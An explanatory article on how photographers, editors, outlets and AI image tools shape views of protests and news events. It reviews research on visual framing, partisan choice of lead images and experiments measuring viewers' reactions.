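# How the choice, reuse and AI generation of images shape views of protests and news events

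## What a protest picture shows and what it leaves out

Visual framing means making some aspects of an event prominent through what a picture includes, leaves out and emphasises. Most of it involves no deception. A photograph shows a limited area from one position, and an editor with room for one picture has to drop the others. Researchers have studied protests closely because marches spread over many streets and hours, people disagree about them, and most people who form an opinion of a march did not attend it and know it from a few pictures.

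The wider idea of framing comes from communication research, where scholars still argue over how to define it. According to *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025), the most widely accepted definition is Robert Entman's from 1993, in which framing means selecting and emphasising some aspects of reality to promote a particular interpretation. This definition implies intent, so it needs some care when applied to pictures, because a picture's frame can result from a deadline or a blocked street as easily as from a political aim.

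### Four levels of a picture

Many studies of news photographs use a model that Lulu Rodriguez and Daniela Dimitrova proposed in 2011. It divides a picture's content into four levels, and the lower levels support the higher ones. In *Visual Representation of the 2020 Black Lives Matter Protests*, Gondwe and Bhowmik (2022) applied the model to pictures of the marches that followed the killing of George Floyd.

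The denotative level of a picture is who and what it literally shows. A photograph of young men smashing a police car denotes the young men, the police car and the damage.

The stylistic level, also called the semiotic level, covers camera angle, distance, colour and light. By convention, a close-up signifies intimacy, a medium shot a personal relationship, and a long shot context and public distance. A viewer might imagine talking to a marcher whose face fills the frame, but could barely make out the same marcher in a photo taken from a rooftop.

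A picture's connotation is its symbolic meaning. A picture of a police officer hugging a Black man at a protest has a different connotation from one of the same officer hugging a white man, because viewers interpret it in light of history that the picture does not show.

The ideological level concerns whose worldview the picture supports. If pictures repeatedly show protesters as looters and officers as guardians of order, together they reinforce a stereotype about who is legitimate, even when each picture is accurate.

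Unlike the lowest level, the upper levels depend on the viewer. In *Visual Framing in the AI Era* (El Damanhoury, Winkler, Lokmanoglu and colleagues, 2026), thirteen trained coders classified 7,292 pictures from al-Qaeda and ISIS publications. When coders from different countries disagreed, the team gave more weight to the Middle Eastern reading, because that was the publications' main audience. Coders don't need such a rule to count the people in a photograph. The team then tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the pictures. It did moderately to very well on literal content and worse on style and symbols.

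### The protest paradigm and the solidarity frame

The protest paradigm is a pattern of news coverage that stresses conflict, disorder and oddity over the protesters' reasons. The researchers Chan and Lee coined the term in 1984, in work on how journalists had covered protests in Hong Kong in the 1970s. Later scholars divided the paradigm into narrower frames. *Visual Framing at Scale* (Kim and Chen, 2026) lists these as riot (violence and lawlessness), confrontation (clashes with the authorities) and spectacle (drama and sensation). Researchers usually contrast them with a debate frame, which reports the arguments. The paradigm persists partly because reporters on deadline get information fastest from the police.

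The solidarity frame stresses unity, peacefulness and commitment. Researchers often describe it with the acronym WUNC (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment). Photographs that use this frame show linked arms, shared banners and calm, full streets.

Some devices of the protest paradigm, such as quoting officials but no marchers or leaving out the cause of the march, have no direct equivalent in a photograph, but a photograph can show police lines and weapons. Kim and Chen tested which visible details go with which frame, using 245 news pictures of Black Lives Matter protests from major US outlets. Two people sorted the pictures into protest paradigm, solidarity frame or neither, and Kim and Chen used a statistical model to relate these labels to the visible details. A visible clash between police and protesters multiplied the odds of the protest-paradigm label by about 43, and the presence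 of police by about 31. Gestures of solidarity multiplied the odds of the solidarity label by nearly seven. Colour contrast and saturation made no clear difference.

The figure for clashes partly reflects the coders' instructions, which defined the protest paradigm by confrontation. The figure for police is more informative because the presence of officers was still strongly associated with the paradigm after accounting for clashes. Some pictures fitted neither frame, such as one of the back of a single protester's head.

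Some researchers who study the paradigm also criticise it. Harlow and Brown (2023), in *A New Protest Paradigm*, complain that researchers have spent decades asking whether it applies to particular cases and too little time on the power relations behind the coverage. Jiménez-Martínez, Orchard and Herrada (2025), who analysed 361 television reports, point to studies in which its usual frames don't account for important parts of the coverage. Kim and Chen also cite research suggesting that negative portrayals have become less common. The paradigm is best treated as one recurring pattern, since plenty of protest coverage doesn't fit it.

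### Why a photograph cannot state a cause or a proportion

A still picture cannot express "because", "after", "most" or "a few dozen of the ten thousand", as a sentence can. Kim and Chen explain this in terms of syntax, since the parts of a photograph do not combine, as words do, into propositions about causes and general facts. A picture of an officer with a raised baton and a man falling backwards records where two people were for a fraction of a second. It does not show whether the man had thrown a bottle, the officer had charged without warning, or the man had tripped over a kerb.

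A close picture of a fight also doesn't show whether the fight was the whole event or a hundredth of it. A wide shot from a roof gives some evidence of numbers, but only for the part of the street inside the frame and only at the moment it was taken.

So viewers usually get the cause and the proportion from the caption, the headline or what they already think about protesters and police. This makes pictures useful for hinting. *Detecting Frames in News Headlines and Lead Images* (Tourni, Guo, Daryanto and colleagues, 2021) repeats an older observation that an image can convey a provocative meaning that readers would find unpalatable in plain words. For example, an editor who would never write "these people are criminals" might still print a photo of a masked man next to a fire. Arora and colleagues note that a picture may also contradict the article beside it.

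Viewers have difficulty noticing any of this because photographs seem closer to the truth than text does, and people often react to them emotionally before evaluating them. Experiments can test how far such reactions change opinions.

### From the street to the feed

A protest picture depends first on where the photographer stands and when they press the shutter. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A small piece of the whole picture* (2007), a newspaper photographer describes an antiwar rally in Washington that drew thousands. One black-clad group, the only one the photographer saw looking for a confrontation, rushed the Capitol steps and clashed briefly with police. The photographer still thought the clash was important to record because it was part of the scene and made compelling pictures.

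For much of the press, a wire agency comes next. Agencies such as the Associated Press sell photographs to many newspapers at once, and the papers can choose only from the agency pictures they are sent. Good Authority, a political science site, describes this process in the coverage of Hurricane Katrina, where the agencies made the first cut and newspaper photo editors made the second. Digital Trends watched three New York Times editors choose 15 to 25 photographs for a weekly feature from a set of roughly 180. It reported that this set was what remained of the 30,000 photographs that had come in that week.

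Studies inside newsrooms attribute the choice of picture more to routine than to an editor's taste or politics. *Visual Gatekeeping* (de Smaele, Geenen and De Cock, 2017) found that, at a Flemish newspaper, newsroom culture and the rhythm of the paper mattered more than individual photo editors' preferences. *From Actors to Context*, a study of five French-language dailies in Belgium, France and Switzerland, found that several people negotiated the choice, with no single person in charge. The outcome varied with the time available, whether the picture was for print or the web, and how much engagement they expected from readers.

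In *You are editor* (2011), MPR News showed readers two photographs that the same Associated Press photographer had taken at one Occupy Wall Street protest. Newspapers had put the one of a protester clashing with a policeman on their front pages, though the protest had been largely non-violent. Liz Spayd, then managing editor of The Washington Post, responded that most of the paper's Occupy pictures had shown peaceful demonstrations, and that this one was "the most original and the most newsy" of that day's pictures. Both claims can be true, but a reader who saw only that Saturday's front page did not see the peaceful pictures.

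Online, a shared article typically appears as a preview with a headline, perhaps a sentence or two, and the lead image, or main picture. Many people scroll past without opening the article, so whoever picks the lead image chooses the only picture from it that they will see.

The audience then chooses which pictures to share. Schwalbe, Silcock and Candello point out in *Gatecheckers at the visual news stream* that anyone with a phone can take and distribute pictures, and that users pass them directly to one another. In *A picture's worth*, Ko (2023) examined a large collection of tweets about Black Lives Matter protests and found that people's choice of pictures followed their attitudes to the events. Citizens' posts can also fill gaps in news coverage. Gondwe and Bhowmik found pictures of police brutality in such posts that were absent from the CNN, Fox News and MSNBC pages they compared,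 although their sample included only 50 citizens' pictures.

### One march, four authentic pictures

Suppose 10,000 people march through a city and photographers take 500 pictures. At one junction, 50 people, some of them police, get into a fight, and 40 of the pictures show the fight.

The people in the clash make up at most 0.5% of the march, but the clash takes up 8% of the photographs because photographers go where something is happening. If an editor picks one of those 40 photographs as the lead image, most readers see only the clash, even though nobody has faked anything or behaved unusually.

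The editor could have chosen differently:

| Picture | What a reader can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The clash | Some people fought with police at one spot | Who started it, how long it lasted, whether 50 or 5,000 took part |
| The crowd, from a roof | A great many people came | What they wanted, and whether anyone fought elsewhere |
| Close-up of a placard | One demand, in a protester's own words | How many people came, and how many shared the demand |
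| An empty corner, tightly cropped | One patch of pavement had nobody on it | Everything beyond the crop, including 10,000 people |

The clash picture fits the confrontation frame, and the crowd picture shows the numbers in WUNC (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment). The picture of the empty corner plays down the size of the protest, as written coverage that follows the protest paradigm often does. Only the placard gives any hint of why people marched.

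The crowd picture represents far more of the people who were there, but it leaves out the fight completely, and a resident who had to shut a shop at that junction would have reason to call it misleading. News is largely about exceptions, so an editor who always printed the typical scene would miss a good deal of it. No single picture is enough to represent the march fairly, but a caption can help a lot. "About 50 people in a march of 10,000 were involved in a clash" gives the proportion that the picture lacks, though only to readers who see the caption.

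### Selecting, recaptioning, altering and generating

Someone who wants to change what people believe about this march has four methods. One is selecting, which means choosing among authentic pictures and describing them truthfully. Cropping counts as selecting because it removes part of a picture and adds nothing.

Recaptioning changes the words that accompany a picture without altering the picture itself. For example, a picture of a fight in another city five years ago might be shared as a scene from today's march. It is then a recycled image, which is a real picture or video presented as showing a different event, place or time.

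Altering an image means changing the picture itself, a practice much older than AI. When Time magazine ran a darkened version of O. J. Simpson's police mug shot on its cover, its editors defended the change as a way to add drama. Some critics saw it as a visual judgment of guilt, according to *Image Vernaculars* (2002). An AI-altered image is a real picture that someone has changed with a generative model, even if only to make it look sharper.

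An AI image generator can produce a picture of an event without a photograph of it. If the march had passed without a fight, an editor would have had no picture of a clash to select, and someone recaptioning would have had to find a photograph of a fight somewhere else. A person with an image generator could have made a picture of a fight by describing it.

A generative image model is software that produces new pictures using patterns learned from a very large number of existing ones. Developers train it on pictures paired with text, many from the internet and social media, so that it links words to visual patterns. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces several designs, including diffusion, which became the basis for many current systems. In diffusion, developers add random noise to training pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from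 noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. If a user requests protesters facing police at night, the output will resemble training pictures that came with similar words. Kim and Chen suggest that a model trained on slanted news photographs may reproduce the slant, but they do not test this.

The four levels of visual framing can also serve as instructions for such a model. Lee, Han and Park (2026), in *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation*, had a language model read a news article and write a specification at each level. For a South Korean article on a labour bill nicknamed "Yellow Envelope", the specification called for a subcontracted worker and a glowing yellow envelope, shown from a low angle in bright light, and ruled out flames and damaged buildings. The image model received only the instructions about content and style. Adding the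 symbolic and ideological levels to its prompt made the pictures less useful for automatically identifying an article's stance.

They then showed 200 Korean speakers previews of nine other articles and asked whether each article supported, opposed or was neutral on its issue. People answered correctly 37.8% of the time with pictures made to express a stance, 30.7% with no picture and 28.0% with the publisher's own photograph. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so even with the best pictures, readers did only a little better than chance.

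## How news outlets choose protest pictures

Readers can rarely tell from one lead image which side an article is on, but large collections of lead images differ between left- and right-leaning outlets. The most detailed evidence comes from *Visual Bias* (2023), the economist Giulia Caprini's study of the lead images of articles that 22 large US news outlets shared on Twitter between December 2019 and December 2020. She collected about 300,000 images and analysed 246,663. She included an outlet only if two rating services, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, agreed on whether it leaned left or right, and each side supplied about half of the articles.

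### Turning photographs into a vocabulary

Researchers can measure slant in text by counting words, but photographs require another method. Caprini ran each picture through Microsoft's image-recognition software, which tags things like fire, cars and banners, finds faces, estimates their expressions and recognises well-known people.

She sorted the results into classes modelled on grammar. "Subjects" are the people in the picture, "adjectives" describe how it shows them (in close-up, near the centre, angry), and "context" covers the surroundings. She also combined elements into pairs and triples, such as a person and a weapon. Pictures lack the word order that helps show which words in a sentence belong together, so she had to rely on elements overlapping or just appearing in the same frame.

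This produced a visual vocabulary of about 11,000 elements. Caprini dropped those that were very rare or appeared in almost every picture. The rest occurred about 3.3 million times in total, or roughly 13 times per picture. The method can only detect differences that the vocabulary covers. The results for environmental news, for example, were too noisy to interpret, and Caprini suspects that the vocabulary lacked the relevant elements.

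### Guessing an outlet's side from one element

Caprini measures partisanship by imagining someone who sees one randomly chosen element of a picture and has no other clue to who published it. The measure is the probability that this person should, on average, assign to the side that published the picture.

Let q_R,j be the share of visual element j among all the elements in right-leaning outlets' pictures, and q_D,j its share in left-leaning outlets' pictures. For someone who sees element j, the probability that the outlet leans right is r_j = q_R,j / (q_R,j + q_D,j). Averaging over the elements and the two sides gives:

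partisanship = ½ Σ q_R,j r_j + ½ Σ q_D,j (1 − r_j)

A score of 0.5 means the sides use every element equally, and 1 means they share no elements.

For example, suppose fire appears in 30% of right-leaning outlets' pictures and 10% of left-leaning outlets' pictures, and pictures are classified only by whether they show fire. Someone who sees a picture with fire should give a probability of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 that it came from a right-leaning outlet. For a picture without fire, that probability should be 0.7 / 1.6 = 0.4375. The average probability given to the correct side is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.4375, or about 0.531, for pictures from right-leaning outlets. For pictures from left-leaning outlets, it is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5625, also about 0.531, so the partisanship score is about 0.531.

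The score looks small for a threefold difference in the use of fire. In this example, a person who always named the more likely side would be right 60% of the time. The score also falls faster than the gap. If fire appeared in 25% and 15% of the pictures, the score would be only 0.508. A result slightly above 0.5 can therefore reflect a difference that someone who regularly reads both sides might notice.

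In a vocabulary of thousands of elements, some rare ones will appear on only one side by chance, and the simple formula would count each of them as a sign of that side. To correct for this, Caprini used a version that leaves each picture out of the tally used to score it. As a check, she also assigned the pictures to the two sides at random, and the score fell to about 0.5.

With the real labels, the scores for the two-week periods ranged from 0.516 to 0.534 and averaged about 0.525. Economists who applied the same measure to speeches in the US Congress got about 0.52 for the years around 2000.

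Caprini also scored the full text of about three quarters of the articles. The average was 0.516, and the highest score, 0.519, came in the two weeks before the November 2020 election. By this measure, the pictures were at least as partisan as the words. That comparison is rough because a list of visual tags is very different from the vocabulary of English. Comparing the left's and right's pictures is more reliable because the same software processed both.

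### Fires, placards and weapons

Caprini then looked only at coverage of the George Floyd protests and ranked the elements by how strongly they were associated with one side. These were the top five for each:

| More typical of right-leaning outlets | More typical of left-leaning outlets |
|---|---|
| Fire | A person and written text |
| A vehicle | A weapon |
| Darkness | Military forces with weapons |
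| A building | A person and a weapon |
| The inside of a building | Police with weapons |

The right-leaning list fits the protest paradigm, which stresses disorder. The left-leaning list includes text, which can give the protesters' reasons when it appears on a placard, but it also includes a lot of weapons. Caprini interprets the weapons as showing tension with militarised police.

The individual entries are less certain than the overall difference. If the ranking scores are treated as ordinary test statistics, only the first three on the left-leaning side pass the usual threshold for significance. The associations also change over time. Across all news, fire became a sign of a right-leaning outlet only after May 2020, so readers could not have learned beforehand to treat it as a sign of slant.

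Pictures on Facebook differed in a similar direction, but only slightly. Among 9,156 pictures that US outlets posted with stories about Black Lives Matter between August 2014 and October 2020, confrontations between protesters and police were about 2.2 percentage points more common at right-leaning outlets than at left-leaning ones, while peaceful crowds and street murals were each about 1.8 points less common. Right-leaning outlets also used more close-ups of faces (15.3% against 12.4%). Close-ups can play down a protest by leaving out the crowd, even when they show nothing bad about it. Centrist outlets used more pictures of peaceful crowds than either side.

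Software sorted the Facebook pictures by the objects in them, so it may have grouped a picture of an officer fighting a protester with one of an officer shaking a protester's hand. In *Visual framing at scale*, Kim and Chen tried to avoid this problem by having GPT-4o look for actions as well as objects.

Kim and Chen had GPT-4o answer fixed questions about each picture, such as whether it shows police, and then used a statistical model to predict the frame from the answers. If they had asked GPT-4o for the frame directly, they would not have known which details decided its answer. To test GPT-4o's answers, they ran it 20 times on each of 40 pictures and compared its most frequent answers with those of two people. Agreement was high for every question.

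They used Google Images to find about 1,500 Black Lives Matter pictures from 16 US outlets, then applied the method to them. When they checked 200 of the predictions by hand, the method was 93% accurate for the protest paradigm and 92% for the solidarity frame. The check included only pictures that the model had placed in one of the two frames, so it did not measure how many the model had missed.

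Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets all used more solidarity pictures than protest-paradigm pictures. Right-leaning outlets used the protest paradigm more than the others did, but the link between an outlet's politics and its choice of frame was weak (Cramér's V of about 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1).

These results are hard to reconcile fully with Caprini's. In Kim and Chen's model, the presence of police is a strong sign of the protest paradigm, but in Caprini's data, pictures of armed police were more typical of left-leaning outlets, which presumably did not choose them to discredit the marchers. A photograph of officers with rifles facing a woman with a placard can make the protest look dangerous or the police look heavy-handed, so counting such pictures doesn't show which impression an outlet wanted to give.

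### Have negative portrayals declined?

Kim and Chen see the large share of solidarity pictures as part of a wider move away from the protest paradigm. They suggest that anti-racist movements have gained moral recognition, and that online campaigns have made these movements so visible that even conservative outlets cannot easily dismiss them. They also think journalists have become more aware of their own habits.

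It is plausible that negative portrayals of protesters have diminished, but the study's evidence for this is weak. It did not compare older pictures with newer ones, and Google's search ranking influenced which pictures it found. One of the two works it cites for the decline is about young people's civic engagement. In its sample of Black Lives Matter coverage, pictures of peaceful, united protesters were the more common kind. That movement had unusually broad support at its height, so the result may not apply to protests with fewer sympathisers.

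### Crowds or children at the border

Outlets also differ in how they picture migration. Whether they show a crowd or a few individuals matters as much here as it does for a march. In *Media choice and audience perceptions*, Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2025) studied coverage of the migrant caravans, large groups who travelled together from Central America towards the US border. They collected 2,006 pictures from tweets by 393 US outlets between December 2017 and October 2021. At least three people sorted each picture into categories such as "women and children", "peaceful crowds" and "police".

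Left-leaning outlets used pictures of women and children more often, and crowds less often, than would be expected if politics made no difference. Right-leaning outlets did the reverse, and also used more pictures of men, police and camps. Centrist outlets had no clear pattern. Events also affected the choice. While the largest caravan was moving through Mexico in October 2018, outlets on both sides often used pictures of crowds.

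Gasparyan and Sirotkina then showed some of the pictures, without captions or sources, to 2,089 people in the US. Democrats rated pictures of women and children as the most accurate, and pictures of police, soldiers and people breaking the law as the least. Republicans rated only pictures of Republican politicians as clearly more accurate than pictures of law-breaking. People in both parties tended to attribute pictures of camps to liberal outlets, though right-leaning outlets had used them more than expected. A reader's sense that a picture is biased is therefore weak evidence of which outlets use it.

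### From difference to intent

Gasparyan and Sirotkina write that their findings point to a "deliberate, non-random selection" of pictures. The statistics support "non-random", because differences this large would be very unlikely if politics and pictures were unrelated. They don't show that editors intended the pattern, which could have arisen in several other ways.

The simplest explanation for the difference in pictures is that the outlets were illustrating different stories. If right-leaning outlets publish more articles about arson and left-leaning ones publish more about police tactics, their pictures will differ even when every editor chooses the most relevant one. Caprini reduced this problem by comparing pictures within a single news issue, but an issue such as the George Floyd protests still includes both kinds of article. The slant may therefore come from the choice of stories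 rather than the choice of pictures.

Some subjects are also easier to photograph than others. *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*, which covers about 500,000 US articles from May 2023 to April 2024, found economic and policy frames much more often in text than in pictures. In articles about war, the text dealt more with foreign relations and crime, while the pictures tended to show speeches and military equipment. No one can photograph a sanctions policy, so a difference between text and pictures isn't necessarily a political choice. These results are approximate, because the two people who labelled pictures to test the software often disagreed about which frames the pictures contained.

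Deadlines and news value also affect which pictures outlets choose. The study of a Flemish newspaper found that newsroom routine mattered more than the tastes of individual photo editors, and an editor in a hurry may take the first usable picture. The Washington Post, which researchers usually class as left-leaning, defended its front-page picture of an Occupy clash as the newsiest of the day. But nearly all outlets have deadlines and want striking pictures, so these pressures better explain why clashes are so common in protest coverage than why one side uses more of them. They could explain that difference if they affected the two sides unequally, for instance if one side had more of its own photographers at the marches.

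*Visions of Migration*, a study of 1,050 pictures of the US southern border from the Associated Press, Getty Images and Reuters, found recurring patterns in how the agencies portrayed migrants, including social separation and unequal power. Outlets that buy from these agencies therefore start with a slanted selection. But if they all start with the same selection, it cannot explain why they choose different pictures from it.

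In *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025) assumed that outlets covering the same event have nearly the same pictures to choose from, so different choices reflect different preferences. They applied this idea to politicians' smiles, using 63,188 pictures of 30 US politicians from 20 outlets between 2011 and 2021.

The researchers first trained a model to predict which outlet had published a picture. It was right 43.8% of the time when given the picture, the headline, the date and the politician's name and party, and 16.7% of the time without the picture. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. They then used an AI tool to add smiles to photographs of politicians with neutral expressions, leaving the setting unchanged, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Counting smiles in published pictures would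 have been less reliable, because politicians may smile more in certain settings, such as formal events with flags, and an outlet might choose those pictures for the flags.

For one unsmiling photograph of Donald Trump from The Washington Post, the model gave a 31% probability that the Post had published it and a 3% probability that the Daily Mail had. With a smile added, the figures were 3% for the Post and 21% for the Daily Mail. To turn such changes into a measure of slant, Mosaffa and colleagues compared each outlet with Reuters, which they treated as neutral. This comparison cancels out any preference for smiles that all the outlets share.

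On average, adding a smile to a picture of a Republican politician multiplied the odds that it came from a strongly right-leaning outlet rather than Reuters by about 1.5, and the odds that it came from a strongly left-leaning outlet rather than Reuters by about 0.64. The pattern reversed for Democratic politicians. The resulting ranking of outlets broadly matched three existing ratings of their politics that did not use pictures.

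This makes differences in the supply of pictures a less convincing explanation, at least for well-covered speeches and press conferences. Differences in supply are harder to discount for protests, because photographers spread out over many streets and an outlet with its own photographer may have pictures that nobody else has. In principle, researchers could use the same method to add a fire to a protest photograph or remove one.

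Outlets with the same pictures to choose from may prefer different ones for reasons other than persuasion. Mosaffa and colleagues describe an editor as weighing the outlet's political position, the picture's visual appeal and its power to attract readers, but their measure does not separate these motives. Readers of a conservative site may click more on a picture of a burning car, and readers of a liberal site on one of a line of riot police. An editor who picks whatever gets more clicks is choosing deliberately, but to please an audience that already holds a view. The published pictures look the same whatever the motive, so researchers would need to know which pictures the editor turned down, and why, to tell the motives apart.

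## How the choice of picture changes what viewers think

Researchers can measure how a picture affects readers without knowing why an editor chose it. They randomly assign readers to groups, give each group the same text with a different picture, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers that is larger than chance would explain is caused by the picture.

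Viewers' answers include estimates of fact, such as how violent a march was, and attitudes, such as whether the marchers deserve support. A good experiment measures both, because a picture can change what people think happened without changing whose side they are on.

### One preview, three pictures

In July 2021, Caprini tested whether the lead images typical of left- and right-leaning outlets shift opinion. The polling firm Ipsos recruited about 2,000 US residents aged 18 to 65, with quotas for age, gender, region and party. Participants read short summaries of five news issues and gave an opinion on each. Later in the survey, they saw a preview of an article on each issue, formatted as it would appear on Facebook, and gave their opinion again.

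For each issue, Caprini showed everyone the same neutrally worded headline and summary. The picture was either neutral or typical of one side, with the kinds of elements that her image analysis had linked to that side.

Only the preview about police budgets used pictures of unrest. The right-leaning picture showed overturned cars and flames at night, with police and firefighters in the distance. The left-leaning one showed officers in riot gear, one holding a weapon. Caprini told people that state and local governments spent about $119 billion a year on police and asked them how much they would spend.

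People who saw the riot police wanted to cut the budget by 3.8 percentage points more than people who saw the burning cars, a difference of about $4.5 billion. Answers varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 44 points, so the shift was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Knowing which picture someone had seen would be almost no help in guessing their answer.

The table shows the difference between the left- and right-leaning pictures for all five issues. A positive number means that the left-leaning picture moved answers towards the Democratic position. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the pictures had no effect.

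| Issue | What people gave | Difference in points, all adjustments | Difference in points, adjusted only for earlier opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police budgets | Preferred change in spending | 3.8 (p = 0.002) | 2.9 (p = 0.006) |
| Nuclear deal with Iran | Probability that Biden would revive it | 2.0 (p = 0.025) | 1.6 (p = 0.159) |
| Inflation | Probability that it would soon return to normal | 2.4 (p = 0.039) | 1.7 (p = 0.184) |
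| Early Covid measures | Approval of how health experts handled them | 2.3 (p = 0.097) | 1.0 (p = 0.290) |
| Juneteenth holiday | Support for it | −0.3 (p = 0.751) | −0.3 (p = 0.845) |

The police result is the most reliable of the five. It is the only one that stays statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold without adjustments for things like age, party and news habits, and the only one that would pass the stricter 0.01 threshold researchers often use when they run five tests at once.

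For Iran and inflation, participants gave forecasts, which are closer to estimates of fact than to attitudes. The pictures were portraits of Joe Biden, either smiling or looking tense, and of Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, either smiling or holding a hand to his head. If these effects are real, people were basing forecasts on facial expressions, even though a portrait contains almost no evidence about future inflation.

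It is unclear which of the two police-budget pictures had more influence. Compared with the neutral picture, the picture of riot police raised the cut viewers wanted by 1.4 points and the picture of burning cars lowered it by 2.4, but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The result also depends on a single pair of pictures, which differed in many ways. Another photograph of a fire or a line of officers might have had a larger effect or none.

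Caprini also estimates that the pictures' effect on views about police budgets was 634% of the effect of the whole preview, but this figure is misleading. Everyone read the text, so no group could show what people would have thought without it. Caprini instead divided the pictures' effect by the difference between the neutral-picture group's average answer and an unchanged budget. That difference was only 0.6 points, and dividing by such a small number produces a large percentage regardless of the text's effect.

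The experiment shows that an outlet can influence readers with a picture even when the text beside it is neutral. Software that rates news for bias mostly analyses the words, so it would miss this. Caprini argues that such software, and fact-checkers, should examine pictures too. Her experiment did not include slanted text, so it does not show whether a picture can strengthen or offset a slanted headline.

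### Differences between the parties

Most of the shift on police budgets came from Republicans. Those who saw the picture of riot police wanted a cut 7.2 points larger than those who saw the picture of burning cars did. Among Democrats, the difference was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the parties therefore depended on which pictures they saw. The figures below allow for the opinions people had given earlier in the survey:

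| What each party saw | How much more Democrats wanted to cut |
|---|---|
| The picture typical of its own side | 9.8 points |
| The neutral picture | 3.5 points |
| The picture typical of the other side | 1.2 points |

Caprini found a similar but weaker pattern for Iran, inflation and Covid. She concludes that partisan pictures increase polarisation, especially among people who read only outlets they agree with. This is plausible, but she extrapolates from one preview per issue. Regular readers of a partisan outlet see hundreds of similar pictures, and the effects might add up or might wear off as the pictures become familiar.

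She also doubts that seeing the other side's pictures would reduce polarisation much. But on police budgets, seeing them nearly closed the gap, and the remaining 1.2-point difference was not statistically significant.

### Conflict, solidarity and the surrounding article

The burning cars in Caprini's study appeared with an article about budgets, and she did not ask people what they thought of protesters. Lu and colleagues (2025) studied views of protesters more directly by comparing pictures of Black Lives Matter protests that emphasised conflict with ones that emphasised solidarity. According to Kim and Chen, people who saw the solidarity pictures viewed the protesters more positively and were more willing to get involved. Kim and Chen report only the direction of these effects, not their size, so it is hard to judge how much the pictures mattered.

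A picture's effect may depend on the viewer's interest in the issue. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015) describe a 2006 experiment by Arpan and colleagues that used photographs of protests with different levels of conflict. Pictures with more conflict led to harsher judgements of the protest and the protesters, but only among people who were interested in the issue. This is a little surprising, because interested people might be expected to have firmer opinions. Perhaps the others paid too little attention to the picture to be affected by it.

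Kim and Chen also cite a study of German students as evidence that pictures of conflict with the authorities increase negative emotions, while pictures of united protesters without police produce positive ones. In that study, *Shiny Happy People Laughing* (Panke, Geise and Heck, 2023), students at one mid-sized university discussed in focus groups what they liked and disliked in protest pictures. Focus groups can help explain why people dislike a picture, but they can't show how much the picture changes opinion, because there are no randomly assigned groups to compare.

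The article around a picture can also frame a protest. In *Protest Coverage Matters*, Brown and Mourão (2021) tested this with an experiment that combined three versions of an article about a Black civil rights protest, framed as a riot, a confrontation or a debate, with two versions of its visuals. People who read the debate version, which treated the protest as legitimate, supported and identified with the protesters more than people who read the other two, and were more critical of the police.

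These results are about whole articles, so they can't be attributed to photographs. *Black Lives Matter Coverage* (Mourão and Brown, 2022) reports a companion experiment that again combined three frames with two visual conditions, this time a story with a picture or without one. This design can show whether adding a picture matters, but not whether a different picture would have changed the result.

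Brown and Mourão found that people's earlier support for the movement had more influence than the frame on how they judged the police and whether they sided with the protesters. This is a reason to expect any one picture to have a small effect, particularly when it shows a movement that most viewers already have an opinion about.

### Police and the impression of violence

*How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (White, English and Eckhouse, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that viewers' factual estimates and attitudes can change separately. In April 2022, the researchers gave 2,710 people in the US a realistic news story about a Black Lives Matter march, with a photograph of nonviolent protesters. About half also saw armed police standing behind barricades and read an extra sentence about the police. The details and photographs came from news coverage of protests in Baltimore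 after the police killing of Freddie Gray.

People then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements. Adding the police raised agreement that the event was violent and that the protesters were out to cause trouble by 0.15 points each, and agreement that the protesters had violent intentions by 0.21. These changes are small, but so are some differences between large social groups, such as the 0.17-point difference between people over 60 and younger people on whether the protesters were out to cause trouble.

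People's stated support for the protesters did not change measurably, nor did their willingness to join a similar group, attend a similar protest or post something positive about one. All four estimates were slightly negative, so a small loss of support is possible, but none was statistically significant.

The police presence made people somewhat more likely to think the march was violent, but did not noticeably turn them against it. White and colleagues suggest that attitudes to protests may be too settled for one story to change. Another possibility is that some viewers blamed the police for the tension. White and colleagues also think that repeated coverage of heavy policing could eventually reduce support by making the whole movement seem violent, but they did not test this.

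Because the photograph and the extra sentence always appeared together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the picture. White and colleagues also chose not to state in the story that the march was peaceful, since real reports seldom describe a protest as entirely peaceful, but this left readers with more to guess.

The presence of police is a weak clue to what protesters did, though it is not unreasonable to guess that there was trouble when riot police turn up. White and colleagues also compiled records of more than 1,000 Black Lives Matter protests between 2014 and 2017. Police attended about two thirds of them, and were more likely to attend if protesters blocked a highway, met in the evening or numbered at least 1,000. But the recorded features of the protests explained less than a third of the variation in whether police attended.

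Seeing armed police also seems to affect some viewers less than others. White respondents rated the protest as more violent when they saw the police, while Black respondents' ratings barely changed. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the difference was statistically significant only for violent intentions. They suggest the reason may be that Black respondents trust the police less, but they did not measure trust.

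Pictures of police do not seem to have a strong effect on attitudes to the police either. *Protest Policing, Normative Alignment, and Riot Gear* (2025) varied whether the officers in a picture wore riot gear and whether officers expressed solidarity with the protesters. It found little evidence that either changed how much people liked the police or supported making them more accountable. This is compatible with Caprini's result. People who saw her picture of riot police wanted larger budget cuts than those who saw burning cars, but they did not differ significantly from those who saw a neutral picture.

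### Which pictures look violent, and to whom

Researchers can learn more about which details of a picture matter by collecting ratings of many pictures and comparing what is in them, whereas an experiment with two photographs can't separate the effects of their many details. In 2017, Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo used annotators' judgements to give each protest picture in their collection a perceived-violence score. Pictures with fire or police tended to score higher, and pictures with signs tended to score lower.

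Such scores are useful for sorting a large collection, but they do not show how much each detail contributes on its own. Fire often appears alongside smoke, darkness and damaged property, so a photograph with the fire removed might look nearly as violent. Signs may lower the score partly because photographers capture them at calmer moments.

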